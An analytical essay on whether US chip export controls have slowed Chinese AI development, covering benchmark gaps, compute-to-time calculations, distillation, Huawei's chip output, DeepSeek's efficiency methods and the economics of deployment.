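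The smallest gaps come from leaderboards on which people compare two answers and pick the one they prefer. Stanford's AI Index found a gap of 2.7 percent on this kind of measure, according to Caixin Global (2026). In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of about 3 percent and called it the lowest on record.

A 3 percent difference in such ratings is weak evidence of how well models handle difficult work. In July, K3 led a leaderboard for website code with 1,679 points, about 3 percent more than the 1,631 of Anthropic's Fable 5. Under the usual rating formula, people would prefer K3's work to Fable 5's about 57 percent of the time. But The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 solved only about 39 percent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics, while some American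 models solved close to 90 percent. Few leaderboard voters ask questions that would expose such a weakness.

### The gap over time

If each new rule had slowed Chinese developers immediately, the gap would have widened after each one. The measurements show no such pattern:

| Date | State of the rules | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Controls of October 2022, repeatedly revised | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 (Epoch AI) |
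| January 2025 | A month after the controls on memory | R1 one to four months behind (from Epoch AI's scores) |
| January to September 2025 | H20 banned in April and allowed again in the summer | 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks (AISI) |
| December 2025 | H200 sales announced | About 9 points, or 8 months at the usual rate (from Epoch AI's scores) |
| April 2026 | Renting abroad still mostly legal | 8 months (CAISI) |
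| June 2026 | Same | 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks (AISI) |
| July 2026 | Same | About 6 months (thezvi) |
| Late November 2026 | Remote access restricted | 65 against 47 points (Artificial Analysis) |

By Epoch AI's measure, the gap grew in the second half of 2025 because progress in China stalled. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145 in July, about two points below the best American models. Moonshot's K2 Thinking in November and DeepSeek's V3.2 in December also scored about 145, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154. The pause in H20 sales that spring and summer might have contributed, but the H20 was mainly an inference chip, and a few months without deliveries would be unlikely to stall three labs at once.

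Export restrictions take time to affect models. Chips that a company already owns keep working for years after a ban, and Nvidia sold the H800 to China legally until October 2023. Building a data centre and training a model then take many more months. The strong result of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 is therefore probably better evidence of the effects of the weaker rules of 2022 and 2023 than of those in force when it came out.

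The gap was narrower in 2026, when rented computing power in Malaysia and Indonesia also expanded greatly. This fits the view that the restrictions work when they deny chips to Chinese labs, and that the labs had been getting around them. But distillation also seems to have grown in these months, so we can't tell from the timing which of the two mattered more.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by a measured average of about seven months. If Chinese models would at best have drawn level without the restrictions, then the restrictions have delayed them by at most that long, and by less if anything else contributed to the gap. The delay could be longer if, as Anthropic claims, China could have surpassed American AI without the restrictions.

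Other things, such as a shortage of talent, probably did contribute. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that DeepSeek had one-twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and that Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. She also says that a shortage of compute makes Chinese labs less attractive to researchers because they have less freedom to try new ideas there. The chip restrictions may therefore have indirectly caused part of the talent shortage.

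### How many months a shortage of chips should cost

A simple calculation converts a shortage of compute into time. Suppose that the compute used to train the best models grows fivefold every year. A lab with a fifth of the leader's compute is then one year behind, because the leader had that amount a year ago. For other ratios, the formula is

months behind = 12 × log(ratio) / log(5).

Rhodium Group expects the United States to have 6 to 12 times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2027, depending on policy. A sixfold deficit equals about 13 months of growth in compute, and a twelvefold deficit equals 18 or 19 months. The observed gap between American and Chinese models has usually been about half as long or less. A compute deficit of only 2.6 times would produce a seven-month gap.

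Accounting for better methods could remove most of the difference. The American leader of a year ago had older methods as well as less compute, and a Chinese lab today can use much of what researchers have learned since, from publications or open models. Suppose that new methods make every chip three times as productive each year and that Chinese labs learn them immediately. American progress is then 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year, and a sixfold shortage of chips puts a Chinese lab only 12 × log(6) / log(15), or about 8 months, behind. A twelvefold shortage puts it 11 months behind.

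The threefold figure is only an illustration, and Chinese labs don't learn everything at once. But the example shows that labs can be severely short of chips and still trail by only seven or eight months. Chinese labs can stay this close by quickly learning what others have discovered, even if they are no more ingenious than American ones.

### Why a stock of chips is not a training run

The calculation also assumes that a country with six times as many chips uses six times as much compute to train its best model. But rival companies each own a share of the chips, and most chips serve users, run experiments or sit idle until other equipment arrives.

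Training a competitive model can require relatively few chips. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained K2 Thinking with about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40 percent of their top speed, 2,000 H100 chips could do this in two months, and 760 could do it in a little over five. The November rule allows Chinese customers about 760 H100s at a foreign data centre without a licence. ChinaTalk estimates that China as a whole had perhaps 2.8 million H100-equivalents a few months later.

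K2 Thinking was trained with about a fifth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023, but scored 19 points higher on Epoch AI's index. xAI's Grok 4 used roughly 120 times as much compute as K2 Thinking and scored only about two points higher, though Epoch AI calls its estimate for Grok 4 speculative. These figures cover training runs but leave out the failed experiments the developers learned from. If a Chinese lab also trained on an American model's answers, the figures leave out the compute used to produce them.

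A country with fewer chips can also concentrate them on fewer training runs. If the United States had six times as many chips as China but split them equally among five labs, each lab would have only 1.2 times as many as a single Chinese lab that controlled all of China's chips. No such lab exists, because at least seven Chinese companies develop their own large models. But each company can put a larger share of its chips into one important run if it runs fewer experiments or serves fewer users. Running fewer experiments may hurt its later models, because it will have fewer new methods to build on.

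The limits on large clusters matter more for newer, larger models than they did for K2 Thinking, because larger models need more compute for every word of training text and for every answer. Zhipu designed its next flagship, GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model it released in November.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that progress in software has made restricting chips a much less effective way to control AI development. It cites DeepSeek, which built a competitive model through better memory management and artificial training data. But Chatham House accepts that the controls limit China's computing power. American labs can also adopt the methods DeepSeek publishes and apply them to more chips, so gains in efficiency help Chinese labs catch up less than it might seem.

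American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* concludes more modestly that export controls can slow China's progress but are unlikely to stop it. It compares them with the Cold War controls on exports to communist countries, which delayed those countries' technological progress without preventing it. China's good models show that the controls haven't stopped it, but the controls may still have slowed it.

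### What distillation contributes

Training a model on a stronger model's answers saves compute because the weaker model doesn't have to find those solutions by trial and error. It helps most with post-training, when a developer takes a model that has learned from general text and trains it for particular tasks.

Post-training has become a major use of compute. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that its share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute rose from about 5 percent in early 2024 to a projected 55 percent by late 2026. A follower that can copy some of the results needs less compute for post-training. In July, thezvi judged that K3 was closer to the American frontier in post-training than in the earlier stage of training, as one would expect if distillation had helped.

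Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation. It attributed the exchanges to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot denied that distillation explained the performance of its K3 model and attributed it to changes in the model's architecture.

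Both sides have reasons to exaggerate. Anthropic competes with these labs and wants tighter restrictions, while Moonshot wants credit for its research. The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much they improved the Chinese models. In thezvi's independent judgement, distillation from Claude was clearly part of K3's success, but far from all of it.

Distillation narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because a developer can't start distilling a stronger model until that model is available. It also works poorly where the stronger model refuses to answer. The Decoder suggests distillation may explain why K3 was so weak at cyberattacks, perhaps because the American models' safeguards kept Moonshot from collecting good examples.

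If distillation from American models contributes a lot to Chinese models, it may partly offset the chip restrictions, whose effect would then be larger than the measured gap suggests. Blocking distillation would then make the chip shortage a greater obstacle, because Chinese labs would have to do more of the work themselves.

### What Chinese executives say about chips

Chinese executives sounded more confident before the November rule. In June, Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, replied that it "won't take that long", as Mint reports. Five months later, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, warned that the group's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years.

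Tencent gave the clearest statement about the effect of the restrictions. On 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, its president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the restrictions would probably slow the company's next model, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*. HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落* adds that the supply of advanced computing power abroad had shrunk, whether a company rented it or built its own data centre. Lau also told analysts that Tencent was getting more out of its computing power every year, the Chinese outlet TMTPost reported.

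Tencent had incentives to blame a chip shortage. Its revenue had fallen short of forecasts, and its capital spending had jumped from 52.8 billion to 81.4 billion yuan in one quarter. It is easier for a company to blame slow progress on US export restrictions than on its own management. Companies that complain about a shortage may also hope that Beijing will give them more support or let in the H200 chips it has blocked.

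But complaining can also hurt a company. Shares in Chinese cloud companies fell after Washington announced the rule, and a company that admits to a delay risks a further fall. It also gives American supporters of the controls evidence that the controls work. Because executives have reasons both to exaggerate the shortage and to hide it, their statements are fairly good evidence that it exists but poor evidence of how much delay it causes. Lau did not say how long the delay would be.

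Chip prices provide some evidence that doesn't depend on executives' statements. A researcher quoted in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) says restricted chips have become more expensive inside China. Growing demand could also raise prices, so the increase shows that chips are scarce but not that the restrictions are the only cause.

### The delays of November 2026

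The November rule is the closest thing to a natural experiment, in which an outside event suddenly changes one condition. Washington renewed its push after a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company. The timing therefore had little to do with the progress of Chinese models. The effects of earlier rules are harder to judge because officials often tightened them in response to Chinese progress.

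Zhipu missed its planned November release date for GLM-5.5, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. One of them said this was partly because safeguards against distillation had become increasingly effective. Zhipu had hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but the same person said the new rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. On this account, the rule can't be the main cause of the missed November date and might explain only a delay beyond December. EconoTimes reports more simply that the latest restrictions delayed the model.

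Moonshot depends more directly on foreign data centres because it rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. It released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the usual six months between major releases could become 12 months or longer if Moonshot lost all its overseas compute. K4 could then be delayed until around mid-2027. This forecast assumes the worst case. Moonshot has been looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

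Ahmed reports a forecast that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, while Epoch AI estimates the present gap at six to seven months. Longer release intervals alone could widen the gap this much. If a lab's new model is three months behind the frontier at release and the lab releases a model every six months, it is nine months behind just before the next release and six months behind on average. With a release every 12 months, the average rises to nine months, even if each new model is still only three months behind at release. The effect would be smaller for China as a whole because different labs release their models at different times.

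None of this had appeared in capability tests by early December. Operators that already served Chinese customers had until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences, so some labs could keep using rented chips for months. Mint reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are also believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips. The announced delays show that companies expect to slow down, but it is too early to tell by how much.

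### Separating the rule from other causes

Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, described the combination of the chip rule and the crackdown on distillation as a "total lockdown" in the short term, in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. For anyone trying to measure the effect of the rule, the combination is a problem. Chinese labs were also short of money and of the memory chips that AI processors need. Each of these causes should affect different labs at different times:

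| Possible cause | Labs that should slow most | When the slowdown should begin |
|---|---|---|
| November rule | Those that rent large clusters abroad | After 19 November 2026, and more clearly after February 2027 |
| Blocked distillation | Those that rely most on American models' answers | Before the rule, as safeguards improved |
| Lack of money | Unprofitable labs without another business | When investors hold back, even if chips are available |
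| Shortage of memory | Those that train on Chinese chips | While Chinese memory production remains low |

Moonshot could suffer from all four. It rents computing power abroad, has no other business to fund its research, and plans to try Chinese chips. The source also told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had already slowed the company, which has begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead. If K4 is late, no one will be able to tell from the delay alone what caused it.

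Some of the causes are also connected. Mint notes that small labs must keep releasing new models to attract investment, so a delay caused by a lack of chips can leave them short of money. The memory shortage is partly a result of earlier American restrictions. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT has begun to make HBM3, a type of high-bandwidth memory, but only a fifth of its output is usable. An estimate of the effect of all the controls since 2022 should include at least part of this shortage, but an estimate for the November rule alone should exclude it.

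Economists often study sanctions by comparing affected companies with similar unaffected ones, before and after the sanctions take effect. If, by the end of 2027, labs that had rented chips abroad have fallen five months further behind the American frontier, and labs with enough chips at home have fallen two, the rule's effect would be about three months. This assumes that the gap between the two groups would otherwise have stayed the same.

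That condition is doubtful for Chinese AI labs. The companies with the most chips at home are also the richest, so they would cope better with any difficulty. There are fewer than ten leading labs, so one failed training run could change the result. Labs also learn from each other's open models. If the rule slows Moonshot, Alibaba may have less to learn from Moonshot's models. In that case both fall behind, and the comparison understates the damage.

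Econometric studies that use patents, sales or research spending to measure the effects of export controls can have large samples, because thousands of Chinese companies have such records. But these outcomes are weak evidence about AI models. A company that can't buy foreign chips may file more patents as it looks for substitutes, while its models fall further behind. An increase in patents therefore wouldn't show whether the restrictions had worked.

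Better data would start with how much compute each lab had in China and abroad before and after the rule, and how much of it each major model used. Release schedules from before November would show which delays were new. American developers could publish how many suspected distillation attempts they blocked each month and which labs they came from. Independent testers could keep using the same unpublished tasks. Tencent released a major version of its Hunyuan model every two months on average in 2026, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, so its delay should become visible first. On its usual schedule, Moonshot would release K4 in January 2027.

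## Have they sped up China's move to its own chips?

Export restrictions could slow China's progress on AI models for a few years and still leave China stronger in the long run. Critics argue that by refusing to sell China its best chips, the United States has given Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won in open competition. If so, the United States has gained a temporary lead in models by giving up influence over the hardware China uses.

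### The case that denial backfires

Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which would profit from selling chips to China, has argued that China should stay reliant on American technology rather than develop chips outside American control, according to the Hindustan Times. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes a more detailed version of this argument in *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. The paper argues that Beijing had plenty of money for chips before 2022 but few willing customers. Chinese companies mostly preferred foreign chips because they were better, even though Beijing had pressed them for decades to buy domestic ones.

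Under the controls, a Chinese company that builds its data centres around Nvidia's chips can lose its supplier overnight, so it has reason to buy a worse Chinese chip as insurance. The manufacturer can then use the money from those orders to develop its next generation of chips, and it learns from the buyer's complaints what to fix. State money also achieves more because the factories it builds have buyers. CSIS puts public funding since 2014 at $150 billion. It also thinks the shortage has pushed Chinese engineers to do original work, such as developing new ways of packaging chips, where they had previously copied foreign designs.

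Some of the numbers fit this account. Chinese toolmakers supplied 10 to 15 percent of the country's chipmaking equipment before the controls tightened and 35 percent by 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, expects about $12 billion in revenue from them in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. Chinese companies' share of the domestic AI chip market had passed 50 percent by July (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*).

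Market share is an unreliable measure here, though, because a restriction can raise Chinese firms' share even if they sell no more chips. Suppose Chinese firms sell 20 units of computing power in China and foreign firms sell 80. If foreign sales fall to 20 and Chinese sales don't change, the domestic share rises from 20 to 50 percent, but the country gets 60 fewer units. Huawei's growing revenue is better evidence, since it reflects actual orders.

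Chinese analysts make the same prediction with some caution. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, Tao (2026) quotes the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, who thinks a long halt in supplies of Nvidia's H200 could speed up the shift to domestic chips. The article appeared in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper with a clear incentive to present the restrictions as futile. However, another expert in the article, Xiang Ligang, expects the gap between the best Chinese and American models to last for quite some time.

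### What DeepSeek did with weaker chips

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, is the usual example of scarcity forcing engineers to economise. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips and then built its R1 model on V3. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900.

Most of the savings that DeepSeek describes in its technical report came from doing less work for each token, a word or piece of a word. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many parts, only a few of which process any one token, so it uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. DeepSeek did most of the calculations with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast as 16-bit ones. It compressed the model's record of earlier text to save memory. It also trained V3 to predict two tokens ahead instead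 of one, so that the model learned more from the same text.

DeepSeek used other methods to deal with the slow connections. A mixture of experts constantly sends data between chips because its experts sit on different ones. DeepSeek let each token use experts on at most four servers, and it avoided splitting single calculations across several chips because that needs the fastest links. It reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication. It also scheduled the work so that a chip could process one batch of data while exchanging another.

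For R1, DeepSeek reduced the computation needed for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and a reward strengthens whatever worked. Developers often train a second model, about as large as the first, to judge each attempt. DeepSeek instead had the model write several answers to each problem and rewarded those that scored above the group's average. For mathematics and programming, simple automatic checks could show whether an answer was right.

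V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek valued this at $5.6 million, leaving out earlier research and failed experiments. Five months earlier, Meta, which had far more chips, had used 30.8 million H100-hours, eleven times as many, on the largest version of Llama 3.1. Meta had chosen a simpler design without experts. A lab with plenty of chips can make that choice, so the comparison does suggest that scarcity pushes labs to use chips more efficiently.

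But most of these ideas were older than the shortage. Google researchers published a large mixture of experts in 2017, and Nvidia built fast 8-bit arithmetic into the H100 for all buyers. Costs were also falling across the industry. Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated in January 2025 that the cost of reaching a given level of ability fell about fourfold a year, and he considered V3 roughly in line with that trend. He competes with DeepSeek and favours the controls, but the age of the methods supports his view. Scarcity best explains the work on connections, but even an unrestricted lab would have wanted some of it, because H100 clusters also lose time when servers exchange data.

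Supporters of the controls add that efficient methods get more out of computing power but don't replace it. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American technology policy group, told The Cipher Brief that frontier developers need both. American labs can also use DeepSeek's published methods on far more chips.

The critics can answer with a point from James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, who notes in the same article that advancing the frontier takes more and more compute, but reaching any fixed level of ability takes less and less. With methods becoming four times as efficient each year, a lab with a quarter of the leader's chips can reach the leader's present level in a year. For a fixed purpose, such as a competent coding assistant or a given kind of cyberattack, efficiency does replace compute after a delay, but Rasser's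 point still holds for anyone who wants to be first.

### How many AI chips Huawei can make

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in Biden's National Security Council, made the most quoted forecast of Huawei's output in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published in December 2025. In his generous scenario, Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, but its production of computing power falls from 4 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent. In his central scenario, Huawei makes half as many chips, and its share falls from just under 3 percent to 1 percent.

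Epoch AI later reached a similar result. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Together they would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, just under 4 percent of the 23 million H100-equivalents expected from Nvidia. Huawei can grow quickly and still fall further behind, because Nvidia is growing too and each of its chips is far more powerful. The newest Ascend, the 950, is about half as fast as the H100, which dates from 2022.

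Both sides can use these figures, because the share matters for the American lead and the growth matters for whether China is building an industry. The 880,000 H100-equivalents are not trivial for China, since ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese firms rented 1.2 million abroad in November.

Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the process the Taiwanese foundry TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips. SMIC's total capacity grew about 10 percent in the year to September 2026, to 1.12 million wafers a month (counted as eight-inch wafers), according to Tao. SMIC also uses that capacity to make large numbers of older, simpler chips, so the total is a poor measure of how many AI chips it can make.

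Defects matter as much as density. A single flaw can ruin a chip, so large chips fail more often than small ones. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 percent of phone processors measuring 137 square millimetres work, but at the same defect rate only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre chips would. Huawei shrank the two pieces of silicon in its AI chips from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400, probably for this reason. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, the smaller size would raise the share of pieces that work from about 18 to 35 percent, but it also leaves less room for computing.

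The tightest limit in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI's estimate of where Huawei gets the memory for its chips shows how much of its growth depends on foreign parts:

| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory of another type, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
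| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips use foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. It calls its smuggling figures highly speculative. Huawei also got many of the processors in its earlier chips from TSMC by ordering them through a shell company. Some of the Chinese industry's apparent response to the controls therefore comes from Huawei using up foreign components. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

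Memory is also where the restrictions could backfire soonest. The December 2024 rule cut China off from the Korean suppliers, which left CXMT, China's largest memory maker, with a guaranteed market. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Only about a fifth of its HBM3 output is usable so far, but yields usually improve with practice. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times to 11 times between 2026 and 2028. But Nvidia's chips will also get more computing out of each gigabyte, so Huawei's share of computing power will hardly change.

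Huawei's plan to get round SMIC's limits is a clearer case of invention under pressure. The company stacks layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding, which needs tools that the American rules mostly don't restrict. Huawei reports that its first stacked phone processor has 54 percent more transistors per square millimetre and uses 41 percent less power. Stacking is much harder with large, hot AI chips, and Huawei doesn't plan to use it in its Ascend AI chips until 2030. Nvidia is pursuing stacking without the pressure of an embargo, and expects to stack denser circuits in 2028.

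### Training on Chinese chips

Chinese chips already run finished models well. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers still struggle with training models, which is far more complex than running them. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks, constantly exchanging data. It also depends on software, and Nvidia's CUDA, the programming platform most AI developers use, is many years more mature than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

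DeepSeek has since made some progress. Huawei says its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version of DeepSeek's V4, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*. In June, the Shenzhen government announced that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips had post-trained a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters, according to James (2026) in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Post-training usually takes fewer chips at once than the first stage of training. Both claims come from parties that want Huawei to succeed.

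V5, DeepSeek's next flagship, would be a harder test, but reports disagree about whether its training has started. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal (republished in the Hindustan Times) that DeepSeek had already been training V5 on Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes only a plan, and Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) places the training in 2027. A strong V5 trained mainly on Ascend would show that Chinese hardware can support frontier training, though the number of chips and months DeepSeek needed would still matter.

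The best evidence so far for the claim that export restrictions have backfired is in software. In September 2026, DeepSeek released free tools for programming the Ascend 950, including code for calculations and for communication between chips. In December, it released the software it uses to run V4.1-Flash for its own users on these chips, according to Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. Epoch AI describes a possible feedback loop in which labs that must use Ascend find its faults, Huawei corrects them, and the improved chips attract more labs. Nvidia built its own advantage this way with American labs.

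DeepSeek's engineers would have had little reason to do this work if they could have bought as many Nvidia chips as they wanted. Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can get it. So the restrictions have probably shifted some of China's best programmers to working on Huawei's problems, which no subsidy had done on the same scale.

### Beijing's barriers to American chips

Beijing, like Washington, now restricts Nvidia's sales in China. When the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China in July 2025, Chinese authorities told companies not to buy it, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it. Chinese authorities then held up sales of the H200 as well. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reports that by mid-May 2026, Chinese companies had bought no H200s, although Washington had approved sales to ten of them.

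McGuire called Beijing's refusal of the H20 a negotiating tactic to get permission to buy better chips. Beijing then refused the H200 too, a much better chip. It may be holding out for something better still, but its refusals now look more like a policy than a negotiating tactic.

Brookings suggests several reasons Beijing might favor domestic chips. Beijing has often accepted worse service for a while to build up a domestic supplier. In the early 2000s it kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments while China UnionPay grew, and Mastercard did not process its first domestic transaction until 2024. Beijing also saw Washington allow the H20, ban it and allow it again within a few months, and does not want its labs to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off. It may think it can manage with domestic chips, and it cares more about spreading useful AI than about having the best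 model.

The worry about an unreliable supplier supports the critics, since American policy directly caused it. The UnionPay story weakens their case. Beijing shut out the card companies long before any chip controls, which suggests that it might eventually have pushed Nvidia out anyway. Brookings also understates how much China still needs American chips. It called renting chips abroad marginal, but estimates put it at about a fifth of China's compute, and Chinese labs prized those chips for training.

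Beijing's barriers weaken arguments on both sides. Supporters of looser rules hope sales would keep China dependent on Nvidia, but Beijing is unlikely to allow enough sales. Even if the controls caused China's turn to its own chips, lifting them now may not reverse it. Supporters of tight rules warn of millions of H200s entering China, but the barriers make that less likely too.

### Would China have done this anyway?

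The standard reply to the backfire argument is that Beijing started first. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours the controls, points out that China set up its national chip fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency part of its industrial plans in 2015. American chip controls took shape only after 2019, so they can't have caused the programme, and they make it harder by denying China the machines, memory and design software it needs.

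China was trying to make its own chips before the export controls, so the dispute is about whether the controls sped this up. CSIS accepts that the effort came first but argues that it was failing. China aimed to meet 70 percent of its chip demand with domestic production by 2025 and reached about 30 percent. Chinese equipment makers' market share barely changed until the controls began, then more than doubled.

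That sequence supports CSIS's argument but doesn't prove it. Chinese tools were improving anyway, and the state also ordered companies to switch. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecom operators to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027. Such orders may be a response to the controls, or Beijing may have intended them all along.

Banning sales of finished AI chips gives Huawei customers, while banning sales of chipmaking machines stops SMIC from making enough chips for them. Without any restrictions, Huawei could have had its chips made by TSMC with Korean memory, as it once did. China would then probably have better AI chips of its own design but less reason to learn how to manufacture them. For this reason, Sanders considers strict enforcement of the equipment controls the most important step. But even these controls create some business for Chinese toolmakers, because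 chipmakers that fear losing American machines replace them with Chinese ones where they can.

### Two earlier embargoes

Critics often cite an American ban on supercomputer parts. In 2015 the US government refused Intel a licence to supply Xeon chips to upgrade Tianhe-2, a Chinese machine. Tianhe-2 was then the world's fastest supercomputer, at 33.9 petaflops (one petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). In June 2016 China presented Sunway TaihuLight, which reached 93 petaflops with 40,960 Chinese-designed processors.

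The ban can't have produced TaihuLight in 14 months. Its designers had worked on these processors for about a decade, and an earlier version already powered a Chinese supercomputer in 2011. Tianhe-2, the machine the ban hit, didn't appear in the world rankings with Chinese replacement chips until 2018, at 61 petaflops. TaihuLight also had slow memory, and memory is Huawei's weak point too. On a test that depends heavily on moving data, TaihuLight managed 0.37 petaflops, compared with 0.58 for the older Tianhe-2.

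The Western embargo on the Soviet bloc lasted much longer, but even after decades the Soviet Union did not have a competitive computer industry. Soviet engineers designed capable machines, such as the BESM-6 of the late 1960s, which carried out about a million operations a second, but factories built only around 350 of them. The Soviet government then decided to copy IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. The first copies went into production in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the System/360's successor. Central planning probably did as much damage as the embargo, though, and Soviet factories never had customers like Alibaba and ByteDance, which can compare suppliers and demand improvements.

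### When would the payoff come?

If export controls weaken China now but strengthen it later, whether they help the United States depends on when AI becomes powerful enough to give a country a lasting military or economic advantage. Suppose the controls leave China with less compute than it would otherwise have had until 2032, and more after that. The controls would help the United States if AI becomes that powerful in 2029, but hurt it if that happens in 2036.

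Nobody knows whether decisive AI will come before the crossover, so a government has to weigh the chances. Let p be the probability that it does, B the benefit of the controls if it does, and C their harm if it comes afterwards. The controls are worth having if p × B > (1 − p) × C, which means that p must exceed C / (B + C). That threshold is one half if B and C are equal, and two thirds if C is twice B.

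Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (February 2026) argued that superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon. It held that scaling up models had "hit a wall" and brought only modest gains, that leading models were becoming interchangeable, and that further progress would come from useful applications. A blockade might have made sense if a few years' delay let America reach superintelligence first. Without that prospect, a blockade mainly deprives American firms of their largest foreign market and makes room for Chinese chips.

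Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and his co-author Tal Feldman agree that much depends on whether AI is heading for superintelligence or a long plateau. According to Brookings, they argue in Foreign Affairs that if superintelligence is achievable, Washington should tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain. Sullivan called the decision to sell H200s to China "nuts". McGuire estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would have brought China more computing power than it could make at home in any year before 2028 or 2029.

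Brookings inferred a low p from a plateau in AI progress, but developments since February show there was no plateau. Within six months, GPT-5.5 improved greatly on GPT-5, scores on FrontierMath's hardest problems reached close to 90 percent, and OpenAI warned that an Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. This doesn't prove that superintelligence is near, since models can improve quickly for years without giving any country a decisive advantage.

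Epoch AI thinks Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030, even if China's memory makers meet their targets. So if the controls made China's chip industry stronger than it would otherwise have been, the added strength would probably appear in the 2030s. That gives the controls several years to work, and they would seem a poor choice mainly to those who expect decisive AI to take much longer than that.

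## Do they speed up or slow down deployment?

A delay to China's best models doesn't necessarily delay the use of AI in China, because most users don't need the best model. Deployment also requires chips, but it uses them differently from training, so the restrictions can have different effects on each. Some of the effects on deployment fall on the United States and on countries outside the race.

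### Why deployment differs from development

Training a model eventually ends, while inference continues as long as people use the model. By a common rule of thumb, training on one token takes about six operations for each active parameter, and processing one token for a user takes about two. Inference has therefore used as much compute as training once users have sent and received three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so inference would match training at about 44 trillion. Ten million people who each use 20,000 tokens a day would reach that total in a little over seven months, and a hundred million would reach it in about three weeks. A lab with enough chips to train a model can easily run short of chips to serve it when it becomes popular.

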